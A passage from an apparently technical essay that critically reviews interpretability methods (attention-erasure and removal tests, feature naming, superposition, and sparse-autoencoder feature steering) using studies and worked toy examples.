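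Both scores depend on the size of S. When S contains all 512 filters, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0 for any ranking, so researchers should report the scores for several sizes of S.

### Erasing attention in text classifiers

Serrano and Smith ran removal tests on token attention weights. They trained classifiers to identify the topic of questions from Yahoo Answers and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Each task had five or ten classes. Some models attended over all the words in a text, while others combined the words into sentences and then attended over the sentences. The tests covered only the last attention layer.

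Erasing an item means setting its attention weight to 0 and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. For example, erasing the first of three items with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 changes the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the vector that represents the text would shrink in a way the model never encountered during training.

The first test was to erase one item from each text. Erasing the item with the most attention almost always changed the output more than erasing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two items had nearly equal attention weights. But the two erasures often had nearly equal effects even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

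In the models with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, 7.6 to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, changed predicted class when the sentence with the highest attention weight was erased but not when a random sentence was. In 84.2 to 89.6%, neither erasure changed the class. This is surprising, since the texts averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the class.

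They then erased items one after another until the predicted class changed, and compared four orders:

- descending attention weight
- random order
- descending gradient, which measures how much a small increase in an item's attention weight would raise the probability of the predicted class
- descending gradient multiplied by attention weight

Removing items in order of attention weight often changed the class sooner than removing them in random order, but it usually did worse than the two orders based on gradients. Sixteen of the models had an encoder, which mixes information from the surrounding text into each item before attention. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order beat the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it lost.

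Part of the reason may be that attention weights have no sign. Suppose a classifier judges a review by a weighted average of three sentence scores, and a total above 0 means "positive":

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 |

The total is 0.9, so the review counts as positive. If we erase sentences in order of attention, we erase A first, which raises the total to 2.8, and then B, which lowers it to 1, so the answer stays positive. The gradient order starts with B, because it has the highest score, and erasing B alone lowers the total to −0.43, which makes the answer negative. Sentence A still matters to this classifier, as evidence against its original answer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that the highest weights might identify items that push towards any class, which their test was not designed to detect. Gains have the same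 limitation, since a high gain doesn't show whether the filter supports or opposes the target class.

The predicted class changed after far fewer removals when the encoder mixed in only neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results, since a recurrent encoder can spread the information in one word over many positions, so that removing any single position has little effect. Information about a dog is probably also spread over many filters halfway through VGG-16.

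### Attention over the layers of a speech model

In a July 2026 study, attention passed a removal test in one condition and failed it in another. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, examined MOSAIC, which detects fake voice recordings, either synthetic speech or replayed recordings of a real person. MOSAIC combines WavLM-Large, a frozen speech model, with 152 handcrafted measurements, such as irregularities in the voice and the energy in each frequency band. It divides the measurements into six groups, and each group attends over 13 of WavLM's layers. The resulting 6-by-13 table of attention weights seems to show which layers the system relies on.

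Won set one layer at a time to 0 in the keys and values and measured how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing a layer tended to raise the error rate more if the layer received more attention (ρ = +0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, there was no clear relationship (ρ = −0.28, p = 0.35). Yet the attention weights were very stable in both conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.993 between the tables of weights when Won resampled the recordings.

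So the stability of attention weights is not evidence that they identify what the network uses. Won also resampled recordings but trained with only one random seed, so a second training run might have produced a different table.

The evidence that attention is unfaithful for synthetic speech is weaker. With only 13 layers, both correlations are very uncertain, and a rough 95% interval around +0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. A bigger problem is that Won measured importance by the rise in errors. When Won removed the whole contribution of the handcrafted measurements, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings, but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The attention path influenced decisions about synthetic speech, mostly for the worse. Removing a layer with a lot of attention and a strong influence could therefore reduce errors, which would lower the correlation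 even if attention tracked influence perfectly.

Won goes too far in concluding that the attention weights for synthetic speech reveal nothing about what the classifier depends on. A better test would compare each layer's attention with the size of the change in the detector's scores, whether or not the change was an improvement.

The method of removal may also matter. A layer whose key is 0 can still receive attention, because the softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight. The other layers then receive less attention than they would if Won had rescaled the weights as Serrano and Smith did.

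### Pushing attention towards chosen words

Researchers can also increase attention to a feature instead of removing it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected of helping language models carry information across a sentence. They changed the attention formula to

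softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

where B is a constant for these tokens and 0 for all others. They used the same constant in every head and layer. At the highest value, 2, attention to the chosen tokens rose by 16 to 24%. These are relative increases. In OPT-1.3B, for example, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

For the most part, performance did not improve:

| Model | Effect of the extra attention |
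|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5 percentage points, with only two random seeds |
| OPT-1.3B | Better over short distances and worse over long ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model is doing rather than drives it. In their view, the chosen tokens contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, not through how much attention they receive. This would explain why adding commas at clause boundaries did help in a separate experiment with GPT-2, where the commas lowered the probability of a target word 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random extra words.

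Checking that attention has moved before looking for an effect is good practice, but Dangal and Shakya checked this only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Since they pushed every head in the same direction, helpful and harmful effects could also have cancelled out. It also isn't entirely clear what they measured, because they report effects in percentage points of "degradation", and their only formula for this term measures how attention falls with distance, not how predictions change.

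Another of Dangal and Shakya's arguments seems to support the opposite conclusion. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. OPT-1.3B was better at recalling a name from that distance, ranking it above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They count this as evidence against attention having influence, but the model that kept more of its attention did better, as we would expect if attention mattered. The study is a reason not to assume that more attention means more influence, but it is not strong evidence that attention has no influence.

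### Two earlier designs

Instead of learning weights and then testing them by removal, one can calculate the weights from a removal test. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, did this to decide which features a network should preserve during fine-tuning. They first trained a new output layer on a frozen network, so that it could attempt the new task. Then they removed each filter in turn and gave filter j the weight

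Wⱼ = softmaxⱼ(loss without filter j − loss with it)

If removing three filters raised the loss by 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Fine-tuning then changed the whole network but penalized changes to each filter's feature map in proportion to that filter's weight. Filters that already helped with the new task tended to keep their responses, while the others could learn new ones.

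With ResNet-101, another image classifier, these weights improved accuracy on all five datasets by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over the same method without them. This suggests the removal test provides some useful information. A comparison with shuffled weights would have shown more clearly whether it matters which filter gets which weight.

DELTA's weights have a clear meaning because they come from an intervention, but they describe the network before fine-tuning. Unlike gains, they depend on the image and its label. The softmax can also make them almost equal. If removing any one filter raised the loss by between 0 and 0.1, the largest weight would be at most about 11% above the smallest.

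Another useful design runs the same removal test on both an adapted network and one that learned the task from scratch. Lin (2024) compared two copies of GPT-2 this way in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*. The task was to choose left or right by comparing numbers for either motion or colour, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The copy trained from scratch needed ten times as many examples to perform as well as the fine-tuned one.

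Lin then disabled each attention head in turn. In the fine-tuned copy, the most important heads were mainly in later layers, and their attention patterns did not look specific to the task. In the copy trained from scratch, accuracy dropped drastically only when Lin disabled heads in the first layer, which attended to the numbers. Lin suggests that the fine-tuned model relies on general language abilities learned in pretraining.

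This is plausible, but disabling a head shows only that the fine-tuned model needs it. The head may have changed a lot during fine-tuning or not at all. To find out, Lin could have restored each head's pretrained weights, which is equivalent to resetting a gain to 1. If disabling a head reduced accuracy but restoring its pretrained weights did not, the model would be reusing an ability the head already had from pretraining.

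### How removal tests mislead

Removing filters may make a network behave strangely because it has never been in that state. In VGG-16, individual filters often output 0, but it is unusual for the same 50 filters to output 0 on every photograph. Performance might then fall because the later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, even if they don't need the information from those filters.

One remedy is *mean ablation*, which replaces a feature with its average value instead of 0. Suppose a filter responds at 4, 5 and 6 on three images, and a later unit passes on only the amount above 4. The unit's outputs are 0, 1 and 2. Setting the filter to 0 makes all three outputs 0, while setting it to its average of 5 makes them all 1. Both changes remove the differences between the images, but mean ablation also preserves the unit's average output, so it disturbs later layers less. Kadem and Zheng (2026),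 in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that mean ablation can still create unfamiliar states for unusual inputs. Researchers can also substitute the response to another input, as in edge attribution patching, although this response may not fit the rest of the image.

Resetting every gain to 1 has the advantage of returning the frozen network to the state it originally ran in. Partial resets produce combinations of gains that may never have occurred during training, but they are usually less drastic than silencing filters.

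Removal can also fail to reveal an important part because another takes over. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when researchers disable other heads. Filters in the same layer can't react to one another's removal, but two of them may carry the same information. In other cases, two filters may be useful only in combination. The next table gives the loss in d′ for three invented networks:

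| Relationship | Remove fur | Remove ears | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each can replace the other | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Each needs the other | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two filters together contribute 0.6 in every network, but removing them one at a time would make them seem useless in the first network and twice as important in the third as in the second. A ranking based on single removals is therefore an imperfect standard for judging gains.

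One remedy is to test combinations of filters. With 512 filters, there are 130,816 pairs, so researchers might test only pairs with similar responses or large gains. Another option is to remove the filters in many random orders and average the loss from removing each one. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, work this way. They give each filter 0.3 in all three networks, which is a fair division but hides how the filters interact, so it makes sense to report the results of single and joint removals as well.

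In transformers, later heads can compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Researchers can estimate how much by comparing the damage from removing a head when the later heads run normally with the damage when their outputs are fixed at their values from before the removal. If the damage is much greater with the outputs fixed, the later heads were compensating.

### Predicting the effect in advance

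In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues proposed two conditions that address some of these faults. *Agreement* means that an explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error that the researchers are willing to accept. *Validity* means that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in hidden tokens, so replacing a token with the "hidden" marker puts the model in a familiar state. They argue that replacing it with zeros or a random token in an ordinary model does not, and that the result may then reflect how the model handles strange inputs.

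Agreement is a demanding condition for gains, because a gain alone doesn't predict an amount. To predict the effect of resetting a gain to 1, we also need to know how sensitive the output y is to that gain:

predicted change = (1 − g) · ∂y/∂g

A gain of 1.4 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give a prediction of −0.2. A gain of 3 and a sensitivity of 0.1 give the same prediction, although 3 is much further from 1. Suppose the observed changes are −0.25 and −0.6. With ξ at 0.1, the first prediction passes and the second fails, perhaps because the output doesn't change linearly over such a large step.

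The choice of ξ can make this test too easy. If resetting any one of the 512 gains changes the output by less than 0.1, predicting no change would pass every time. The test should therefore require an explanation to predict better than "no change", and it should include resets of many gains at once, where the effects are larger and interactions matter.

To satisfy validity, researchers could reset a random selection of gains to 1 at each training step, so that the network is trained in partly reset states. The gains would have to work in these states, though the frozen layers still wouldn't learn to handle them. This would probably change the gains, since training would favour solutions that don't depend on any one filter. The new gains would be easier to test, but they would describe a network trained for this test, which may work differently from one trained only to find dogs.

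## How to find out what a weighted feature represents

Suppose the gain on filter 212 passes every test so far. Retraining always doubles it, and resetting it to 1 undoes the predicted share of the adaptation. We then know that the adaptation depends on doubling filter 212, but this means little unless we know what the filter responds to. Luo and colleagues left open whether their filters match the known dimensions of psychological models. They suggest comparing the network with brain scans of people looking at natural images. This could show that a layer resembles a brain region, but it wouldn't show what any single filter represents.

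### Four ways to name a filter

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the filter most. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same approach for language models, using texts instead of images.

The images that produce the strongest responses may not be representative, however. Suppose a filter responds at 10 to each of 100 dog photographs and at 2 to each of 5,000 photographs of carpets. The top 100 images all show dogs, but carpets account for 10,000 of the 11,000 units of response. Also, if most lawns in the image collection have dogs on them, a filter for grass will look like a filter for dogs. It helps to sample images from the whole range of responses, and to edit the dog out of a photograph and check whether the filter still responds.

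Another method, feature visualisation, synthesises an image by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the filter's response. This avoids confusion from features that happen to appear together in the image collection, but the result depends on the constraints that keep the image from looking like noise. The filter may also respond to patterns that never occur in photographs.

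In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how much such images help people. Participants saw examples for a feature map and then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised examples and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesised images were therefore informative, but less so than the simpler method of showing natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks in which the synthesised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks processed ordinary photographs. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but the result shows that a convincing picture is not enough to establish what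 a filter does.

A third option is to measure the filter's responses to labelled categories. Lindsay and Miller define a filter's tuning to a category as

tuning = (mean response to the category − mean response to all images) / standard deviation over all images

If a filter's average response is 6 for artichokes and 4 overall, with a standard deviation of 2, its tuning to artichokes is 1. Tuning is easy to compute, but it only lets researchers name a feature after a category on their list of labels. Lindsay and Miller used 35 images from each of 20 categories, including artichokes, bathtubs and bakeries. A filter with high tuning to artichokes might respond to anything green, or to overlapping scales.

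Finally, we can change the filter's response and see how the output changes. This shows what the filter does rather than what it detects. The effect depends on the rest of the network and on the size of the change. It may also be hard to say what the filter represents, for example if it makes "Chihuahua", "teapot" and "parking meter" all more likely.

### What excites a filter and what helps the task

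These methods can give conflicting answers. Lindsay and Miller's experiments on VGG-16 are useful here because they set gains both from tuning and from the effect of changing each feature map. For the latter, they calculated

gradient value = −(average of ∂error/∂x)

where x is the feature map's response, and the average covers its positions and a set of images. A positive value means that a stronger response would reduce the error. They divided the gradient values by the largest one in the layer, to put them on a similar scale to tuning, and then used either measure, v, to set the gain to 1 + βv.

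Suppose a feature map has a tuning value of 0.8 for a category but a gradient value of −0.2. With β at 0.5, the tuning method gives a gain of 1.4, which amplifies the map, while the gradient method gives 0.9, which weakens it.

Such conflicts occur even in the last four convolutional layers, where some maps with a tuning above 1 had gradients close to zero or negative. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.5 in late layers, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

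The table gives the largest improvement in accuracy from tuning, and the layers at which gradients did significantly better. Lindsay and Miller used the best β for each category and layer, so the table shows each method at its best.

| Task | Largest improvement from tuning | Layers where gradients did better |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object in two overlaid photographs | 18.8 points, at layer 13 | 5 to 8 |
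| Find an object in a grid of four photographs | 22.8 points, at layer 13 | 5 to 9 |
| Detect stripes of a given orientation | 14.4 points, at layer 10 | 7 |

After a strict correction for testing 13 layers, only layer 6 would remain significant on the two photograph tasks, and no layer would on the stripes task. But the advantage appeared in neighbouring layers on both photograph tasks, so it is probably real.

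At the last layers, the two methods reached the same peak despite their modest correlation, which also suggests that rather different gains can improve performance on a task equally well.

Lindsay and Miller traced the gap in the middle layers to how the changes spread through the network. Amplifying the maps that prefer an orientation at one layer did not necessarily amplify the maps that prefer it at the next. Gains set from gradients didn't clearly favour maps tuned to the target at the layer where they were applied, but by the final layer the maps tuned to the target did respond more. A gain halfway through the network may therefore be easier to describe by its effect on later, better understood filters than by what excites its own filter.

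The right gain also depends on what the network has to output. One task was to detect whether stripes of a given orientation were present, and another was to name the colour of the stripes with that orientation. A filter's tuning to orientation is the same in both tasks, so the tuning method would set the same gains. But the gradients for the two tasks were not positively correlated, and may have been slightly negatively correlated. So even if we could accurately label a filter "vertical stripes", we could not infer from the label whether a task needs more or less of that filter.

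If the gains of Luo and colleagues, which follow gradients, weaken a "dog" filter when the task is to find dogs, the label may still be correct. A filter needs two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what amplifying it does.

Tuning also mostly identifies filters that make the network readier to answer "yes". *Understanding Biological Visual Attention Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the preprint of Lindsay and Miller's study, gives the error rates behind the 18.8-point improvement in accuracy. Misses fell from 69.7% to 19.9%, while false alarms rose from 1.4% to 13.7%. Using these averages in the formulas from signal detection theory, we find that sensitivity rose only from about 1.7 to 1.9, while the criterion for answering "yes" fell from about 1.4 to 0.1. Lowering the criterion alone would have raised accuracy from 64% to about 80%, compared with 83% with attention.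 These estimates are rough because the rates are averages over 20 categories. Lindsay and Miller found that attention worked better than changing the classifier's threshold, but most of the improvement still seems to have come from correcting a classifier that was much too reluctant to report the target.

### Class selectivity and importance

Earlier in 2018, Morcos and colleagues had questioned the idea that selective units matter most. They measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its average response to its preferred class with its average response to the others:

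selectivity = (preferred − others) / (preferred + others)

A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. After scoring the units, researchers removed units and measured the damage. According to Lindsay and Miller's summary, a unit's selectivity did not predict its effect on classification.

A unit can be important without being selective, for instance if it responds to edges that every class needs. A selective unit can also be redundant, so removing it alone does little harm. The result therefore doesn't show that selective units do nothing, but it is a good reason not to rank features by how easily we can name them. Someone looking through 512 gains will notice the filter that responds only to cats, and may overlook ten less distinctive filters that matter more.

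### One filter with several meanings

So far we have assumed that each filter has one meaning. Under the *superposition* hypothesis, which Prasanth K credits to Elhage and colleagues (2022), a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions. It represents each property as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several filters. These directions are nearly at right angles, so the properties interfere little with each other when few of them are present at once.

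Here is a small example, with much more overlap than a large network would need. Two filters represent three properties: fur as (2, 0), lettering as (0, 2) and wheels as (2, 2). Three units in the next layer read them from the filter responses a and b:

- fur = a − b
- lettering = b − a
- wheels = a + b − 2

Each unit passes on only positive values. The code works perfectly for one property at a time, though fur and lettering together would look like wheels. Now suppose that adaptation raises the gain on filter a to 1.5:

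| Photograph shows | Filters before | Fur, lettering, wheels before | Filters after | Fur, lettering, wheels after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1 |
| Lettering | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0 | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0 |
| Wheels | (2, 2) | 0, 0, 2 | (3, 2) | 1, 0, 3 |

The gain strengthens fur and wheels equally, and no gain on filter a can strengthen fur without also affecting wheels. It also adds a trace of each to pictures of the other. If the top images for filter a happened to show only fur, we would report that the network now relies more on fur and miss that it also relies more on wheels.

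With 512 filters, the directions can overlap much less, but a gain on one filter still affects every property whose direction includes that filter. Training may produce a gain that harms one property because it benefits another more. The gain is therefore a compromise among properties and a poor measure of how much any one of them matters.

### Weighting dictionary features instead

Sparse autoencoders are an obvious remedy, since researchers train them to find these directions. An autoencoder describes the activations x as

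x = Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ + e

where dᵢ is the direction of dictionary feature i, sᵢ is its strength on this input and e is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If we give each dictionary feature a gain gᵢ and leave e alone, the activations become

x′ = x + Σᵢ (gᵢ − 1)sᵢdᵢ

In the example, a perfect dictionary would have separate entries for fur, lettering and wheels. A gain of 1.5 on fur would change (2, 0) to (3, 0) without affecting the other two photographs, which is an improvement over a gain on filter a. But a gain on a clearly labelled feature can still have unwanted effects. The wheel unit would still pass on 1 for the picture of fur, because the later layers were trained with fur at its old strength.

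In 2025 and 2026, researchers adapted models by changing the strengths of dictionary features, but neither method below trains one fixed gain for each feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. It tests how well a dictionary trained on the original image encoder describes the encoder after several kinds of fine-tuning. The measure is unexplained variance, which is 0 for a perfect description and above 1 for one that is worse than always outputting zeros.

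| Model | Unexplained variance | Overlap with original features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on all changes | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old dictionary was useless. This test is stronger evidence than Prasanth K's comparison because it applies the dictionary to full activations, the kind of data the dictionary was trained on.

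Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, fine-tunes the encoder with two penalties. The first discourages changes that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages dictionary features from becoming active on images where they were inactive in the original model. Since the dictionary always keeps the same number of features active, the second penalty pushes the encoder to keep the old ones and change their strengths. In their example, the original model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck, and the adapted model strengthens "ladder" and weakens "red paint".

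They report that SAE-FT matches or beats the best existing methods on ImageNet and on altered versions of it. But they say the simple penalty on all changes already recovers most of the robustness, so the main benefit of the dictionary may be control over which features change.

SAE-FT is harder to interpret than a list of gains. The whole encoder changes, and a feature's strength can go up on one image and down on another. Training also rewards the encoder for staying close to the dictionary, so a good fit afterwards isn't independent evidence that the features' old names still apply. Researchers could check by collecting the top images for the "ladder" feature again after fine-tuning. Gains in a frozen network avoid this particular problem because the filters in front of them don't change.

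### Steering a language model through its dictionary

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze the language model and trained an adapter that computes, from the activations at one layer, how much of each dictionary feature to add or subtract at each token. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and trained the adapter to make the answers marked as better in a preference dataset more likely. On average, it changed 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

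| Model | Version | Preference loss | Maths accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| 2B | All weights fine-tuned | 2.19 | 4.4% | – |
| 2B | Feature steering | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| 9B | Original | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| 9B | All weights fine-tuned | 2.74 | 77.8% | – |
| 9B | Feature steering | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The win rate comes from another language model's judgments of the written answers. Steering clearly learned the preference objective, but it ruined the text. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that steering pushed some features to extreme strengths, much as the stronger fur signal in the example activated the wheel unit.

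They then used a language model to sort the dictionary features by their descriptions. "Style" covered formatting and punctuation, while "alignment" covered ideas such as honesty and safety. When they switched off the steering of style features, the preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 in the smaller model and from 2.46 to 3.21 in the larger one. Switching off the steering of alignment features raised it only to 2.63 and 2.67, respectively. They conclude that preference training rewards presentation more than honesty.

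Gains on unnamed filters can't give this kind of result. Ferrao and colleagues confirmed the result by intervention instead of just reading the steering values. It is convincing as a description of the adapter, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. The fully fine-tuned 9B model kept its mathematical ability and the steered one lost all of it, so the two must have learned quite different things.

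The features' names may also be unreliable. Agreement between the automatic sorting and human judgements was moderate, from 0.45 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Descriptions of dictionary features usually summarise the texts that activate them, so they have the same weakness as tuning. For example, "Punctuation in code" was among the features that the smaller model's adapter amplified most, but adding a lot of that feature to an ordinary answer may have an effect that its description doesn't suggest.

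When Ferrao and colleagues retrained the adapters without the style features, maths accuracy fell from 7.1% to 2.0% in the smaller model but rose from 0% to 18.6% in the larger one. They attribute the difference to style features in the smaller model that serve several purposes. If so, the dictionary had not separated meanings as fully as it was supposed to.

Ferrao and colleagues also found that fixed steering vectors reduced the preference loss less than their adapter did. This doesn't rule out gains, because a fixed vector adds the same amount to every input, whereas a gain of 1.5 adds nothing when the feature is inactive and more when it is strong. A natural next experiment would be to train one gain per dictionary feature in a frozen model.

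### What the dictionary leaves out

Such an experiment would still depend on the dictionary. One problem is the remainder, e. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It cites an earlier experiment in which this replacement made GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Chen, Engels and Tegmark fine-tuned the language model with LoRA to work with the dictionary. This closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss in the Gemma models they tested, but it also changes the model we wanted to explain.

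Adding e back, as in the formula for gains, avoids the loss in performance, but the gains can't change the information in e. For the original CLIP encoder, that would be about 22% of the variance. If the most useful change for a task is a change to e, training has to approximate it with dictionary features, and an explanation based on their gains will be partly an artefact.

The size of the dictionary matters too. A small one might have a single feature for dogs, while a larger one might split it into 100 breeds. Raising the weight of the dog feature from 1 to 1.5 has roughly the same effect as raising the weights of all 100 breeds by the same amount. But an L1 penalty on changes would be 0.5 for the single feature and 50 for the breeds, so training could settle on a different adaptation just because the dictionary is a different size. A reader might also describe the first change as simple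 and the second as complicated.

A dictionary's training data also determines which features it contains. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, in which a dictionary trained on chat data had a feature for refusing requests, and one trained on general text did not. If we adapted a model to refuse more often using only the second dictionary's features, the change would have to appear as gains on features with other labels. A sensible precaution is to repeat the adaptation with dictionaries of different sizes, trained on different data, and to trust only the parts of the explanation that appear each time.
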